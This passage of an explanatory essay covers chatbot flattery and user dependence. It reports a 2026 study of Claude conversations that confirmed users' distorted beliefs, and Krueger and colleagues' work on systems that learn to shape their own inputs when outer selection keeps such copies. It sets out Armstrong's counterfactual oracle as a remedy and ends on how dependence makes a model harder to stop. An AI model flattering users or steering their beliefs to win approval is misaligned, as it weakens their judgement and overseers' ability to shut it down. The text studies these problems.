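*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found similar evidence in ordinary use. The study used automated classification to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a theory of persecution or scripting a personal message for the user to send. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and were more common when people discussed relationships or their way of life. Users nevertheless rated the riskier conversations favourably. Mitchell and colleagues cite this as a sign that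 an exchange can feel helpful while it weakens independent judgement. The study didn't assign people to conversations, so it can't show that the answers caused the distortion, but it suggests that training on those ratings would produce more such answers.

### Training without a reward for influence

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike analysed the general problem in 2020. They called it auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that a learning system's outputs change the inputs it later receives. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by learning what its readers like or by making their tastes easier to predict.

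In their simulations, systems that trained only on immediate reward usually did not use the second route. That changed when the researchers added an outer process that ran several copies, periodically compared their results and kept the better ones. A copy that had changed its own inputs in a way that improved its results could now be kept, even though its training had never rewarded the change. A company that trains a model on single answers and then picks the version with the best usage figures runs a similar outer process.

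As a remedy, the researchers moved the copies between groups of users, so that no copy benefited from changes it had caused. This would be hard to do with ChatGPT, since one model serves a very large number of people and is affected by the habits it has helped them form.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, had proposed a more radical separation, which he set out with Xavier O'Rorke in 2017. His *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

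1. The system writes an answer, and the software hides it.
2. A random device decides whether anyone may see it. Suppose it keeps one answer in 100 hidden.
3. If the answer stays hidden, people wait for the event and score the answer for accuracy, and training uses that score.
4. If people do read the answer, it earns no score.

A published forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that ruins the bank. If the forecast is hidden, it can't affect the outcome, so the forecaster can score well only by predicting what would happen without it. Scientist AI uses the same idea in its question about a world in which the AI's answer has no effect.

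The method removes the reward for influencing people, but answers can still influence them. Depositors who read an honest forecast may still withdraw their money. The method also needs an outcome that someone can check. No later event settles whether the woman should ring her sister, and a comforting answer has no effect unless someone reads it. For advice, a company could use a weaker version that has people other than the user judge the answers and ignores the user's approval. These judges may flatter less, as the Reddit voters did in the study by Cheng and colleagues, but they can't tell whether the advice worked.

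### Usefulness and dependence

A rise in requests may mean only that the answers have improved, since people also return to good dictionaries and good doctors. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company that ignored approval and repeat use would lose much of its information about its own failures.

Separating the two explanations requires evidence other than request counts. One sign of dependence is that people carry on after saying they want to stop, and without enjoying it. De Freitas and colleagues found this, though only for a minute or two. Another sign is a gap between how people rate an answer and how they fare afterwards. The most informative test would be to take the product away from a random group of regular users for a month, or give them a plainer version. If their work suffered and they wanted the original back, it was useful to them.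 If they managed as well or better and were glad of the break, much of their earlier use was habit.

OpenAI's removals of GPT-4o interrupted use for a huge number of people, but there was no comparison group, and the public heard mostly from those who minded. The user who missed a partner for creative writing had probably lost something useful. The one who missed his "emotional balance" may have lost a helpful support or a habit that kept him from finding a better one, and his words fit either possibility.

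Whether a chatbot truly helps people or only flatters them matters less for shutdown than for their welfare. One that helps with someone's work or loneliness is at least as hard to give up as one that only flatters, and its users have better arguments for keeping it. If such a model later turned out to be dangerous, the people best placed to stop it by no longer asking it anything would have the most to lose.
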